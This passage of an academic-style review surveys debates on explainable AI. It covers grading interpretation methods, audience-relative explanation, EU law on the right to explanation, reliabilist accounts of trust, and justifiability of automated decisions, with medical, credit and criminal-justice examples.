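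Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, turned these three demands into the first of five tiers for grading interpretation methods. The tiers require progressively stronger evidence:

1. The model predicts well, and the interpretation describes it accurately and is relevant to the task.
2. Independent experts have reviewed the results, ideally without knowing which are real findings and which are decoys. This guards against plausible rationalizations.
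3. The results stay the same under small changes to the data, and everyone involved understands them in the same way. (A statistician and a regulator may mean different things by "bias".)
4. The method works on dozens of datasets and tasks.
5. Someone has acted on the results, for example by running a new experiment, and the outcome has confirmed them.

Sanchez and Yu gave their best ratings to iterative random forests, which look for combinations of features that many decision trees use together. In a study of a heart muscle disease, this method suggested five genes or pairs of genes, and laboratory experiments confirmed four of them. Sanchez and Yu gave lower ratings to a method that traces how a language model grades prostate cancer from pathology reports. Urologists found the highlighted words relevant, but the parts of the network it identified did not correspond to steps in a diagnosis.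 These ratings illustrate the framework but hardly test it, because Yu helped develop all the methods and the work on iterative random forests inspired the tiers.

One of Sanchez and Yu's cases also shows that an interpretation can be useful without describing the model accurately. Generative causal testing starts with a model that predicts brain activity from text. A language model summarizes the phrases that most excite one brain region as a hypothesis, such as "body parts", and writes a story meant to excite that region. Researchers then play the story to people in a scanner. Sanchez and Yu graded the method "robust" on the fifth tier but only "partial" on the first, because the summary may oversimplify the model or include details the language model made up. If the story excites the region, the scan confirms a claim about the brain, but it does not show that the predictive model relied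 on the concept in the summary.

### The questions different people ask

In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) argues that opacity is a lack of knowledge, so whether a system is opaque depends on the person. Engineers may know every parameter of a network and still be unable to explain what it does, while other people may have no use for the parameters. Using a bank's system for assessing loan risk as an example, Zednik matches people's roles to four questions from the neuroscientist David Marr's account of how to explain the mind.

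| Who is asking | Question | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| A teller who enters data | What does the system do? | How to enter a date of birth, and which output to pass on |
| A loan officer | Why does it do this? | That an output of 0.794 means a fairly high risk |
| An applicant | Why does it do this? | Which factors, such as low income, led to the refusal |
| A regulator | Why does it do this? | Whether the system associates foreign birth with risk |
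| A software engineer | How does it do this? | Which internal steps connect the inputs to the output |
| A hardware engineer | Where does this happen? | Which components store and process the data |

For Zednik, a "why" question is about the pattern in the world that the system has learned to follow. This is the question that matters to the right-reasons view. Zednik illustrates it with an old and probably apocryphal story about a network trained to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones. All the friendly tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the enemy tanks under cloud, so the network learned to recognize the weather. A list of its correct classifications would answer the "what" question without revealing the problem. A map of the pixels that most influenced its classifications would probably highlight the clouds, and an officer deciding whether to fire could then see that the network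 was not responding to the tanks.

Such a map answers the "why" question only if a person can recognize what the highlighted pixels show. Zednik notes that networks often rely on subtle patterns that people have no name for. Someone who needs to know a model's reasons may therefore be unable to use the best explanation available.

### A simple model that doctors could not fully explain

Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, give the most explicit definition of this kind. They define a system as explainable to an audience to the extent that someone can give that audience information that enables them to draw the inferences they need for the purpose at hand. A fridge's owner may understand it well enough to keep food fresh but not to repair it. The question of whether the owner understands the fridge has no definite answer unless a purpose is specified.

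Nyrup and Robinson apply the definition to a model that predicts whether patients with brain injuries will recover consciousness within a year. Researchers built it for a military hospital in Beijing, and it was 88 percent accurate on new data, some of it from another city. Its predictions could affect decisions about life support. The researchers had some justification for calling the model interpretable, since it is a linear function of nine features, including the patient's age and activity in known brain areas, and anyone could work through the calculation.

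Whether that is enough depends on who is asking:

- **Neuroscientists doing further research** can compare the nine features with earlier findings, so the model is highly explainable to them.
- **A doctor deciding whether to use it at a new hospital** needs to know whether the same patterns will hold there. Childhood poverty, depression, antidepressants and even meditation can alter activity in one of the brain networks the model relies on. Nobody knows enough about how these effects interact with brain injury to say whether the model will work on a different population.
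- **A doctor treating a patient** needs to combine the prediction with other evidence. If a blood test also suggests recovery, it should add much less confidence when it reflects the same brain activity that the model has already measured.

The case is a strong objection to defining interpretability as simplicity. For the second and third purposes, the doctors need knowledge about the brain that simplifying the model would not give them.

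Some audiences do not ask for reasons. Nyrup and Robinson describe a hospital that introduced a model for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Its clinicians wanted to know what data the model used, how its developers had tested it and which decisions it was meant to support. They were not interested in the cause of a patient's sepsis, because the treatment would be the same. In 2026 Nyrup and five co-authors revised the framework. Their abstract, in Aarhus University's *New article by Rune Nyrup*, describes explanation as an activity with a goal and a setting, and draws on research into how people learn about AI.

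### How much truth understanding requires

Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that explainable AI should aim for understanding, which does not require a literally true description. A subway map gets distances and tunnel positions wrong, but this makes the network easier for passengers to understand, as long as the lines, stations and connections are right. Similarly, Páez thinks that a simplified model can help people understand a neural network if it is close enough to the original for their purpose, they can follow it, and they know where it stops being reliable.

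Páez rejects a weaker kind of understanding, in which people know only what a system is for and which outputs go with which inputs. Someone who only adjusts the inputs and watches the outputs has little basis for predicting how the system will behave in new conditions. To trust a model when the data change, people need at least a partial grasp of how it works. This would count against LIME, which Páez classes as a method that does not open the black box.

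Zerilli argues in *Explaining machine learning decisions* that when a machine takes over a human job, people should usually accept the same kind of explanation from it that they accept from other people. When a city council bans tall buildings, for example, residents want to hear that the council wanted to protect local parks and believed the ban would do so, rather than see scans of the councillors' brains. The machine's explanation has to be short enough to understand and has to predict what the system will do much better than chance, but it need not match the internal computation.

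An explanation of this kind can expose a bad reason. Zerilli's example is the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow. Treating the classifier as if it believed that snow means wolf is enough to reject its reasoning, without tracing its calculations. But Zerilli accepts that people sometimes need more. If a system relies on a pattern that surprises experts, such as the link between asthma and survival, knowing the pattern does not tell them whether to act on it. They also need to know its cause, which is sometimes unknown.

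### What European law asks for

Legislators have to decide who should receive an explanation and what the recipient should be able to do with it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Zednik noted in 2019 that the meaning of "logic" was unclear and suggested it should refer to the patterns a system has learned about the world.

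The EU Court of Justice interpreted the phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this requirement. It might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see.

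The algorithm itself would be the most faithful account of the decision, but it fails this test because the customer could not use it. The word "actually" also excludes an invented account. Whether the explanation would reveal a bad reason depends on what the company includes. Suppose a lender gives one point for every 1,000 euros of income and 15 points for being born in the country, and requires 60 points. It refuses an applicant born abroad who earns 48,000 euros and so has 48 points. The lender could truthfully say that another 12,000 euros of income would have changed the decision, or that being born in the country would have. Only the second statement reveals the discrimination. An explanation of the principles actually used should include both, but an applicant who hears only the first cannot know that anything is missing.

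The EU's AI Act has separate rules for systems that it classes as high-risk, including many that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 covers what developers must tell the organizations that use these systems. A bank, for example, must be able to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately, and the instructions must cover matters such as accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that explains its output. These instructions might reveal that a system works badly for some group of people, but they need not identify the features behind a prediction, so a developer could comply without discovering that the system relies on a shortcut.

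Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets someone who suffers a significant adverse decision based on certain high-risk systems ask the organization that made it for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The explanation would reveal a bad reason if it was one of those main elements and the organization knew about it, but a bank that bought its system from another company may not know.

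An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported that month. Article 13 will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in listed areas such as credit and employment, and from August 2, 2028 to those built into regulated products such as machinery. Article 86 falls in a chapter with a general start date of August 2, 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems. The rules for classifying those systems were also postponed, so probably no one can rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

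### Whether a comforting falsehood would qualify

If an explanation only has to be useful to its audience, a comforting falsehood might count as a good one. Nyrup and Robinson imagine that a model predicts a patient will not wake from a coma, and relatives who believe in astrology ask why. If the explanation's only purpose is to help them tell a coherent story about the illness, an account of the positions of the stars might do this well. Nyrup and Robinson accept that it would then be a good explanation.

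Nyrup and Robinson reply that comfort is rarely the only purpose. Relatives usually also want the story to be true, but the stars neither affect the patient's recovery nor play any part in the model. If doctors did aim only to comfort relatives, critics could call this paternalistic and possibly manipulative. Nyrup and Robinson think this criticism is stronger than the claim that astrology can never explain anything. They also leave open the possibility that a meaningful story sometimes matters more than accuracy at the end of someone's life.

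The other accounts rule out the astrological story more directly. It lacks the descriptive accuracy that Murdoch and colleagues require and the resemblance to the model that Páez requires. It would also fail Zerilli's test, because nobody could use it to predict the model's output for the next patient.

A false explanation that predicts well is harder to exclude. Suppose a tool for parole decisions uses features correlated with race but not race itself, as Rudin thinks COMPAS may. An explanation that cites race might still predict the tool's scores accurately. Zerilli calls such an explanation somewhat misleading but still valuable, because it draws attention to the social causes of the correlation. Someone who only wants to know which defendants will get high scores could use it. But a lawyer who relied on it to argue that the tool took race as an input would be wrong, and a developer who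 tried to remove race from the inputs would not find it there.

How much falsehood an explanation can contain therefore depends on its purpose. Someone deciding whether to trust a model in new conditions needs to know what its predictions depend on, because a correlation that makes a false explanation work today may not hold in those conditions. For that person, explanatory pragmatism leads back to the right-reasons criterion. A lender, who usually writes the explanation, may mainly want fewer complaints. But under Nyrup and Robinson's definition, the relevant purpose is the one at issue among the people discussing whether the system is explainable, which need not be the lender's. A regulator can therefore judge the same explanation by whether it enables applicants to detect discrimination.

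## Trust from tested reliability, without interpretation

All the views so far ask people to understand something about a model before they trust it. Reliabilist philosophers think that good evidence of reliability can be enough. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, gives the example of heart patients who check their own pulse after getting a pacemaker and gradually stop because the device keeps working, even though they never learn how it works. Jacovi and colleagues would call this extrinsic trust, and reliabilists do not regard it as second best. Reliabilism concerns only what Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, call reliance, not the goodwill that trust between people may also require.

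### Epistemic opacity

The argument starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's work on computer simulations. Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know, at that time, all the elements of the process that are relevant to knowledge. It is essentially opaque if human limits prevent the person from ever knowing them all. In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) take these elements to be the steps that justify the result. A mathematician can go through every step of a proof, and someone who knows a computer's circuits can account for every step of a program that prints two words. But if a diagnostic network performs ten billion multiplications to read one scan, checking them at one per second would take more than 300 years.

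If people had to check every step before believing a result, they could not believe most computer simulations either. Durán and Formanek therefore look for justification outside the computation.

But Humphreys's definition sets a very high standard. A person can know the main reasons for a prediction while knowing few of the steps behind it. In the newsgroup study, for example, people learned that a classifier relied on the word "Posting". *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) describes narrower kinds of opacity, such as not knowing why a network gives a particular output, or why training gave its parameters the values they have. These questions may be answerable even when no one can check every step.

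### Beliefs that come from a reliable process

In 1979 the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Durán and Formanek state the principle as follows:

If S's believing p at time t results from a reliable process m, then S's belief in p at t is justified.

Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, illustrate reliabilism with two bird-watchers, an expert and a novice, who both identify a bird as a pink-spotted flycatcher. Both are right, but the novice is guessing, so only the expert's belief is justified. The expert may be unable to describe how they recognize the bird. On Goldman's account this does not matter, because the process is reliable whether or not anyone can explain it.

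Durán and Formanek's computational reliabilism holds that researchers may believe a computer simulation's results if the simulation produces trustworthy results most of the time. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends this to machine learning and treats reliability as a tendency to give correct outputs over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not come up yet. A good record is evidence of this tendency, but a model can also get a good record on easy cases.

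Goldman does not require anyone to show that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek add that scientists should give reasons for relying on a particular test or method. This makes their version better suited to questions of trust, because a doctor who uses an untested model that happens to be excellent may satisfy Goldman's principle but has no grounds for confidence in the model. But the requirement also means that each test of the model needs support from something else, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this ends.

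### Indicators of reliability for one diagnostic model

The 2018 paper names four sources of reliability: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. In a later chapter, Durán calls these "reliability indicators", adds more, and sorts them into three types. The discussion below applies them to an invented network that checks chest X-rays for tuberculosis.

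| Type | Indicator | How it would apply to the X-ray network |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Verification: the program carries out the intended calculation | Engineers check that the hospital's installation gives the same scores as the developers' version |
| Technical performance | Validation: the outputs match the world closely enough for the intended use | Researchers compare its outputs with laboratory tests on the same patients |
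| Technical performance | Robustness analysis: substantially different models agree | Developers train networks of several designs and see whether they flag the same patients |
| Technical performance | History: the methods have worked before | Developers choose a design that has succeeded on other scans and avoid known causes of failure |
| Scientific practice | Expert knowledge | Radiologists help choose the scans and decide what counts as a positive case |
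| Scientific practice | Integration with established knowledge | Developers use an accepted definition of the disease and check that the results fit what doctors know about it |
| Social assessment | Debate, replication and trials | Other hospitals repeat the tests, publish objections and measure whether patients benefit |

None of these indicators is conclusive. Networks of different designs might agree because they all learned the same shortcut from the same scans. Durán accepts that indicators can conflict, that their importance varies from case to case, and that computational reliabilism does not yet have a way to weigh them. Two hospitals could therefore look at the same evidence and disagree about whether the network is reliable enough.

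Durán argues that accuracy alone does not make a model reliable. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish criminals from non-criminals, and it reached an AUC of 0.954. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, which suggested that it had not simply memorized the photographs. Durán still considers it unreliable because whether someone is a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the researchers had built no theory or evidence about crime into the network.

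This verdict is sensible, but it resembles the right-reasons criterion. Durán rejects the classifier because the shape of a face is no reason to believe that someone is a criminal. People can reach that conclusion without examining the network, since faces are all it receives. But a chest X-ray may contain both signs of disease and irrelevant marks left by a particular hospital's equipment, and knowing that a network receives X-rays does not tell people which of these it uses.

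Durán's more favourable example is BenevolentAI, a system that searched biomedical data and proposed baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. Other scientists warned that the drug could leave some patients more vulnerable to other viruses, and the researchers who had used the system accepted limits on when its suggestion applied. Durán thinks that scientists could justifiably believe the suggestion even if the system had no biological knowledge built in, once they had related the drug to what they knew of the disease and clinical trials had supported it. This approach works well for drug discovery, where scientists can test a suggestion before they rely on it, but doctors often have to act on a diagnosis before anyone can find out whether it was correct.

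### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors have long relied on treatments they could not explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and they have used lithium to stabilize mood for half a century though it is still uncertain why it works. Doctors have also harmed patients by acting on plausible but mistaken explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials proved them wrong. London concludes that when causes are poorly understood, people should judge a model by its tested results, and that a general preference for simpler, less accurate models would lead to more deaths.

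London applies this to the pneumonia model too, and argues that the mistake would have been to use it for a decision it hadn't been tested on. London would restrict each model to tasks for which it has been validated, and would require trials that measure patients' health. This policy could have kept the pneumonia models out of triage without anyone inspecting how they worked. But a trial, like monitoring after release, might have exposed the asthma problem only after patients had been harmed.

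Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, objects that London compares two different kinds of thing, since lithium is a treatment and a diagnostic model makes or supports a decision. Doctors who do not know how lithium works can still explain why they prescribed it, for example by citing trials in which it helped people with similar symptoms. This objection only partly succeeds, because doctors who follow a well-tested model can likewise cite its results on similar patients. They still cannot say which facts about their own patient led to the diagnosis.

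### Krishnan's challenge and Buijsman's replies

In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) questions whether people should ask for interpretability at all. Krishnan argues that the word has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can tell whether a given technical property counts as interpretability. People also usually want interpretability as a means to something else, and treating it as the goal hides other ways of getting what they want. Reliability may give them justified beliefs, for example, and if they are worried about discrimination, they can measure results for different groups and look for bias in the training data.

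The complaint about meaning is weaker when the question is narrow, such as whether a classifier changes its answer when someone covers the snow in a photograph. Krishnan's argument about alternatives is stronger. Buijsman agrees that people can do much of the work against discrimination without explaining the model, but doubts that the alternatives are as good for judging individual predictions. Software can flag a patient who is unlike those in the training data, but it can't show whether the model has handled that patient sensibly.

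A similar problem arises when a doctor and a model disagree. Krishnan suggests finding out whether they used the same information, because agreement between sources that used different information is stronger evidence. Buijsman replies that if the doctor and the model reached different conclusions from the same information, people still need to know which of them weighed it better. Computational reliabilists can recommend deferring to whichever is more reliable. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) calls this insufficient for now, noting that most experts do not go as far as calling such systems superior to doctors.

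Even a clear difference in reliability would not show who is right in a particular case. Suppose a model diagnoses 90 of 100 patients correctly and a doctor 85, and they disagree about 19. The model must then be right in 12 of the disagreements and the doctor in 7. Always deferring to the model is better than always following the doctor, but it gives those 7 patients the wrong diagnosis. Knowing the reasons for each diagnosis might help the doctor recognize some of these cases. Buijsman notes that whether people catch more mistakes this way is partly an empirical question.

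Buijsman also answers two arguments that explanation is useless or out of reach. The philosopher Scott Robbins argued that people can judge a model's reasons only if they already know which considerations are acceptable, and that they could then write those considerations into an ordinary program instead of using machine learning. Buijsman replies that people can often recognize a good reason without being able to write a complete set of rules. For example, they can tell whether someone drives well, though nobody has written down everything a good driver does.

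In the other argument, Durán and Karin Jongsma pointed out in 2021 that a tool for explaining a black box needs justification itself. If people must explain each tool with a further tool, the regress never ends. Buijsman replies that many explanation tools are not black boxes, and that some correctly describe part of a model's behaviour. For instance, a tool may report that a slightly higher income would have changed a loan decision, and anyone with access to the model can check this by entering the higher income. Such a test stops the regress, and reliabilists need a stopping point too, since their own tests depend on other tests.

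These replies show only that explanation may still be necessary. Buijsman says they are not a positive argument for requiring it, and thinks whether it is needed depends on the stakes and on how well people can detect mistakes by other means.

### Running a model instead of looking inside it

Shen makes the boldest claim, that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, while being able to run the model is both. For a given contract, in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, Shen defines the model's trustworthiness as

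P(S(f, T, D) = 1 | B)

where f is the model, T is the set of tasks in the contract and D is the kind of data it covers. S is 1 if the model fulfils the contract and 0 if it does not, and B is the available evidence about its behaviour. Shen calls each piece of evidence, together with the conclusion it supports, a behaviour certificate. For example, if a classifier recognizes a picture but mislabels a rotated copy, it will probably mislabel other rotated pictures.

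Shen distinguishes four levels of access. At level 0, people do not know that the model exists. At level 1, they know about it but can run it only to a limited extent. At level 2, they can run it whenever they like on any data. Level 3 adds an understanding of how it works. Shen argues that level 2 is sufficient without level 3, because people who can run a model on any task and data can measure whether it fulfils the contract.

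Shen argues that interpretability is not sufficient for trust by comparing models with software. Programmers can trust a short program after reading it, but they test long ones even after reading them carefully. The computer scientist Donald Knuth once warned readers about some code, "I have only proved it correct, not tried it." Shen accepts that knowing how a model works inside can be enough when both the model and the contract are simple, so the claim that people must run the model applies only to complex cases.

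People can run a model on any input, but they have to decide which inputs to test. Someone testing the pneumonia model could have entered the same patient with and without asthma and seen that asthma lowered the predicted risk. But they would have had to think of asthma, and to know that the lower prediction was wrong for triage, because a model's outputs do not include the correct answers. Shen acknowledges that the data named in a contract may be unavailable before release, and that people must then infer how the model will behave from other evidence. Interpretability can help with this. In one of Shen's examples, an analysis finds that a classifier uses spoons to recognize chocolate sauce, so it will probably make mistakes on images of a spoon without sauce.

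LIME does not look inside the model either, so Shen's argument counts against a general requirement to look inside models, but not against finding out what their predictions depend on.

### Reliable under which conditions

A single reliability figure can hide the failures in use that Grote, Genin and Sullivan describe in *Reliability in Machine Learning*. Suppose a model is right for 95 percent of adults and 60 percent of children. It will be right 91.5 percent of the time in a hospital where nine in ten patients are adults, and 67 percent of the time where only two in ten are. A doctor treating a child in the first hospital could cite either 91.5 or 60 percent as the model's reliability, and reliabilists need to say which figure justifies the doctor's belief.

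Buijsman, in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, argues against counting every possible input. An AI system may be reliable over a substantial range of inputs and unreliable over everything that someone could feed into it, and people can still be justified in using it within that range. Someone still has to decide where the range ends. Durán gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, but only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to local doctors' judgements in South Korea and Denmark. Durán suggests that it was reliable only locally. (Reporters also found that IBM had exaggerated its abilities, and disagreement with local doctors does not prove that it was wrong.)

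Knowing what a process responds to can help people find where it stops being reliable. Smart and colleagues describe how dragonflies find water by the polarized light it reflects. This usually works, but oil polarizes light even more strongly, so dragonflies land in pools of oil and get stuck. A biologist who knew that dragonflies follow polarized light could predict this problem before seeing it, but knowing only how often they found water would give no reason to worry about oil. Grote similarly argues that opacity in medical models is a problem insofar as it makes it harder to ensure that a model generalizes or that doctors use it well. Reliabilists can accept knowledge of a model's reasons as further evidence of reliability, but then they can no longer call it irrelevant to trust.

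### Rare errors and unfair decisions

Humphreys favoured a form of reliabilism but also raised a problem for it. Some errors are so serious that a single one should end people's confidence in a system, even though it hardly changes the success rate. In 1996 the Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 37 seconds after launch because a number was too large for the space allotted to it in the guidance software. That software was reused from Ariane 4, where it had worked on every earlier flight.

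Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, replies that such errors arise when people have relied on the wrong indicators of reliability. An indicator may be inadequate, as when tests of face recognition on uncovered faces are weak evidence of how well it works on people in masks. It may be incorrect, as when researchers treated accuracy as proof that a network could recognize criminals. It may also be missing, as with NarxCare, an American system that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs. NarxCare wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name, and nobody had checked whether the system could tell pets' prescriptions from their owners'.

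Durán also separates random errors from systematic ones. If an error does not recur when someone runs the algorithm again under similar conditions, it may be bad luck and no reason to withdraw trust. A learned model's errors will rarely be of this kind because, as Shen notes, a model normally gives the same output for the same input. For systematic errors, Durán's proposals include making claims of reliability conditional, so that people trust a face recognition system for uncovered faces and reconsider when masks become common.

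These replies explain how reliabilists can revise their trust without giving up reliabilism, but they do less to help people foresee errors. People noticed the need for a check on pets' prescriptions after the system's error had harmed a patient, and they cannot use a list of indicators to find out what else they have forgotten. Durán is mainly concerned with when belief in an algorithm's outputs remains justified, not with how engineers should prevent its errors.

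Smart and colleagues raise a different objection, that using a reliable model can still wrong someone. They accept that reliability can justify believing a model's output, and they think demands to explain black boxes are probably misplaced if belief is the only concern. But a risk score may correctly predict how many of 10,000 prisoners will be rearrested without explaining why any one of them would be. A prisoner kept in jail longer because of that score cannot challenge it by giving the model new information or arguments. For decisions like this, they want human procedures around the model that let people contest the outcome and hold someone responsible for it.

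## Justifying the decision instead of explaining the model

A prisoner kept in jail because of a risk score may not care how a computer produced it, but will want to know whether there is a good reason for the extra time. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, think this is the right question to ask about automated decisions in general. They argue that people can trust a model that is both reliable and justifiable, even if nobody can explain how it works. They call a model justifiable if there is an acceptable ethical justification for the benefits and harms people can expect from its use.

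They require more than reliability, because an accurate model can raise moral questions that neither its accuracy nor an explanation would settle. One of their examples is a neural network from Stanford that predicts which patients will die within 3 to 12 months. A doctor could understand exactly how the network made a prediction and still not know whether sharing it would respect the patient's dignity and autonomy.

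### Motivating and normative reasons

The argument depends on a distinction from the philosophy of action. A motivating reason is the reason that moved someone to act, whether it was good or bad. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action or belief, whether or not it moved anyone.

Babic and colleagues illustrate the difference with John, who fears he has caught a blood-borne disease. When a donation van visits his university, he gives blood because he knows the service will test it and tell him the result. His wish to find out is his motivating reason. It explains the donation but does not justify it, because his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk. John knew this but didn't bother to go. Conversely, a healthy person who gives blood only to impress a friend has a poor motive, but there is still a good reason for the donation, because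 patients need blood.

A model has no motives in the ordinary sense, but Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, suggest that the nearest equivalent is whatever causally connects its features to its prediction. On the right-reasons view, the considerations that led the model to its prediction must be good ones. The 2026 paper requires only that good considerations exist and that people can state them.

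### The argument for leaving the model closed

Post hoc methods such as LIME are meant to give motivating reasons. Babic and colleagues think these methods give rationalizations instead, because they fit a simple model to a prediction after it has been made. Babic and Cohen compare them to a judge's clerk. A prisoner who has just lost a parole hearing asks the clerk why. The clerk looks through the morning's decisions, notices that everyone who won parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison, and gives the lack of one as the reason. This explanation fits the data, but the clerk has no idea whether the judge cared about diplomas. If the successful prisoners had all worn blue T-shirts, an explanation based on T-shirts would have fitted equally well.

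The comparison is somewhat unfair to LIME. The clerk only looks at past decisions, whereas LIME runs the model again on altered inputs, which is more like asking the judge to decide the same case with a diploma added. But the other half of the argument doesn't depend on how well these methods work. People can look for normative reasons by thinking about the decision itself, without looking inside the model. Machine learning can still be useful after people agree on the good reasons. A law school might decide that only grades and test scores should count, and still need data to find the best way to combine them.

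Babic and colleagues find a precedent in the courts. An American appeal court usually accepts the trial court's findings of fact. It looks for legal errors and checks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, but does not try to find out whether the judge, perhaps a former prosecutor, privately favours the police. Different legal arguments can support the same ruling, and judges may not know what really moved them.

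The analogy is imperfect, because the trial judge wrote the reasons that the appeal court reviews. A black box's output comes without reasons, so somebody else has to supply them afterwards, which American courts do not always allow. Babic and Cohen cite *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), in which the Supreme Court ruled that courts may uphold a government agency's action only on the grounds the agency relied on when it acted.

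Babic and colleagues' main example of a justification concerns Tom, a patient whom an algorithm has placed low in the queue for a kidney. To answer him, they would compare him with the other patients on how badly each needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, and how many years of good health it would bring. They might also insist that race and religion play no part, whatever the consequences.

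The same reasoning can show that a decision is unjustified. In an extreme version, the queue has 100 patients. The first 50 are white, aged 51 to 60 and in poor health, and the other 50 are black, aged 21 to 30 and in good health. Tom is number 57. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify this, although they consider whether a fair lottery might. They do not settle whether a justification should address the process, the outcome or both. In practice the two are hard to separate. A lottery would put all 50 white patients first about once in 10²⁹ draws, so this order would be strong evidence that something other than chance had produced it.

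Babic and colleagues also argue that understanding a model is not enough for trust. They imagine a simple, transparent rule for allocating organs that weighs all the accepted factors properly, but also cuts a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car. Anyone who read the rule would trust it less. The example is a good argument against treating transparency as a goal in itself, but it also shows why transparency is useful, because people could see that the rule was bad only by reading it. Babic and colleagues accept in a footnote that understanding can be enough for distrust.

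### What people are owed

Babic and colleagues think only some automated decisions need a justification. They see no point in justifying each trade by a financial algorithm, but think people may have a right to a justification when an institution distributes something scarce, such as medical care. For decisions in between, people might have to apply for one, as they do for an appeal. A justification gives critics something to examine, and offering one shows respect for the person who loses out. Babic and colleagues want people to write these justifications because they doubt that machines can or should choose between moral principles.

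Vredenburgh (2022) makes a stronger demand in *The Right to Explanation*. In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced a secret, complicated model to help decide which teachers to fire, and the teachers could find nobody to explain its results. Vredenburgh argues that people who cannot avoid an institution's power must be able to have a say in its rules, adapt to them and challenge mistakes. They are therefore owed the rules, the main reasons for them, and information about what people generally have to do to get a particular result.

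Vredenburgh distinguishes stating a rule from justifying it. Stanford Rewired's *Here’s How to Build Trust in Algorithms* applies this distinction to Eric Loomis, who received a six-year sentence in Wisconsin after an algorithm rated him likely to reoffend. Telling Loomis that the rating reflected his criminal record would only describe the decision. A normative explanation would also have to justify using a criminal record to predict reoffending.

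Vredenburgh agrees that people seldom need the motivating reasons behind a particular decision. An Australian system, for example, looked for overpaid welfare benefits by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over every fortnight. If someone earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year and claimed benefits while out of work for the other half, the system would calculate an income of 1,000 dollars for every fortnight and might issue a demand for repayment. Once campaigners had publicized the method, people could correct such mistakes without learning more about how the system had handled their own case.

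But they did need to know the method that the system actually used. A respectable justification based on another method would not have revealed the error. Vredenburgh therefore requires explanations to be true, though they may be simplified. For high-stakes decisions that impose harms or distribute entitlements, Vredenburgh would rule out opaque procedures if people have no chance to learn how to comply with the rules. By contrast, *No right to an explanation* (Karlan and Kugelberg, 2025) argues that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, people have no such right.

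*AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* (Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer, 2024) argues that in medicine, the patient must be able to accept the justification. Its example is Alice, who has advanced cancer and hopes to live another six months to see her granddaughter's birth. An algorithm designed to maximize quality-adjusted life years, a measure that combines the length and quality of life, recommends palliative care, and her doctor cannot tell her why. The recommendation may rest on a prediction that chemotherapy would fail, or only that it would cause discomfort, which she would gladly accept. Reliability does not solve this problem. Even a doctor who has known a patient for thirty years, and is right about what would suit her, takes over her decision by asking her simply to trust the recommendation.

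Muralidharan and colleagues argue that an accurate explanation of the algorithm may not help either. Suppose it recommends palliative care to another patient, Hal, largely because he plays badminton, which happened to correlate with that recommendation in the training data. If Hal were told this, he might reject advice that was right for him. They propose adding a second program that writes a justification, which need not match how the first program reached its recommendation. For Alice, the justification might be that chemotherapy would add only six months of life and cause moderate discomfort. The doctor would check the medical claims, and Alice could answer that she wants those six months. A 2026 policy paper on Singapore, *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation*, likewise proposes judging medical AI tools by their justifiability when they are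 not explainable.

This works if the doctor can confirm from another source, such as clinical trials, that chemotherapy would add six months. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, discusses a harder case, in which an AI system recommends removing both of a patient's breasts to treat cancer. Holm argues that doctor and patient cannot properly decide together without knowing why the system predicts that this will work better than the alternatives, however well researchers have validated it. The doctor can justify the operation with other evidence if there is any, but if the prediction is the only ground for it, the patient has to ask what the prediction depends on.

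### Outputs that anyone can check

Some outputs avoid this difficulty because people can check them without knowing how the model produced them. If a model gives 83 × 97 as the factorization of 8,051, anyone can confirm it with one multiplication, whether the model calculated the answer, memorized it or guessed.

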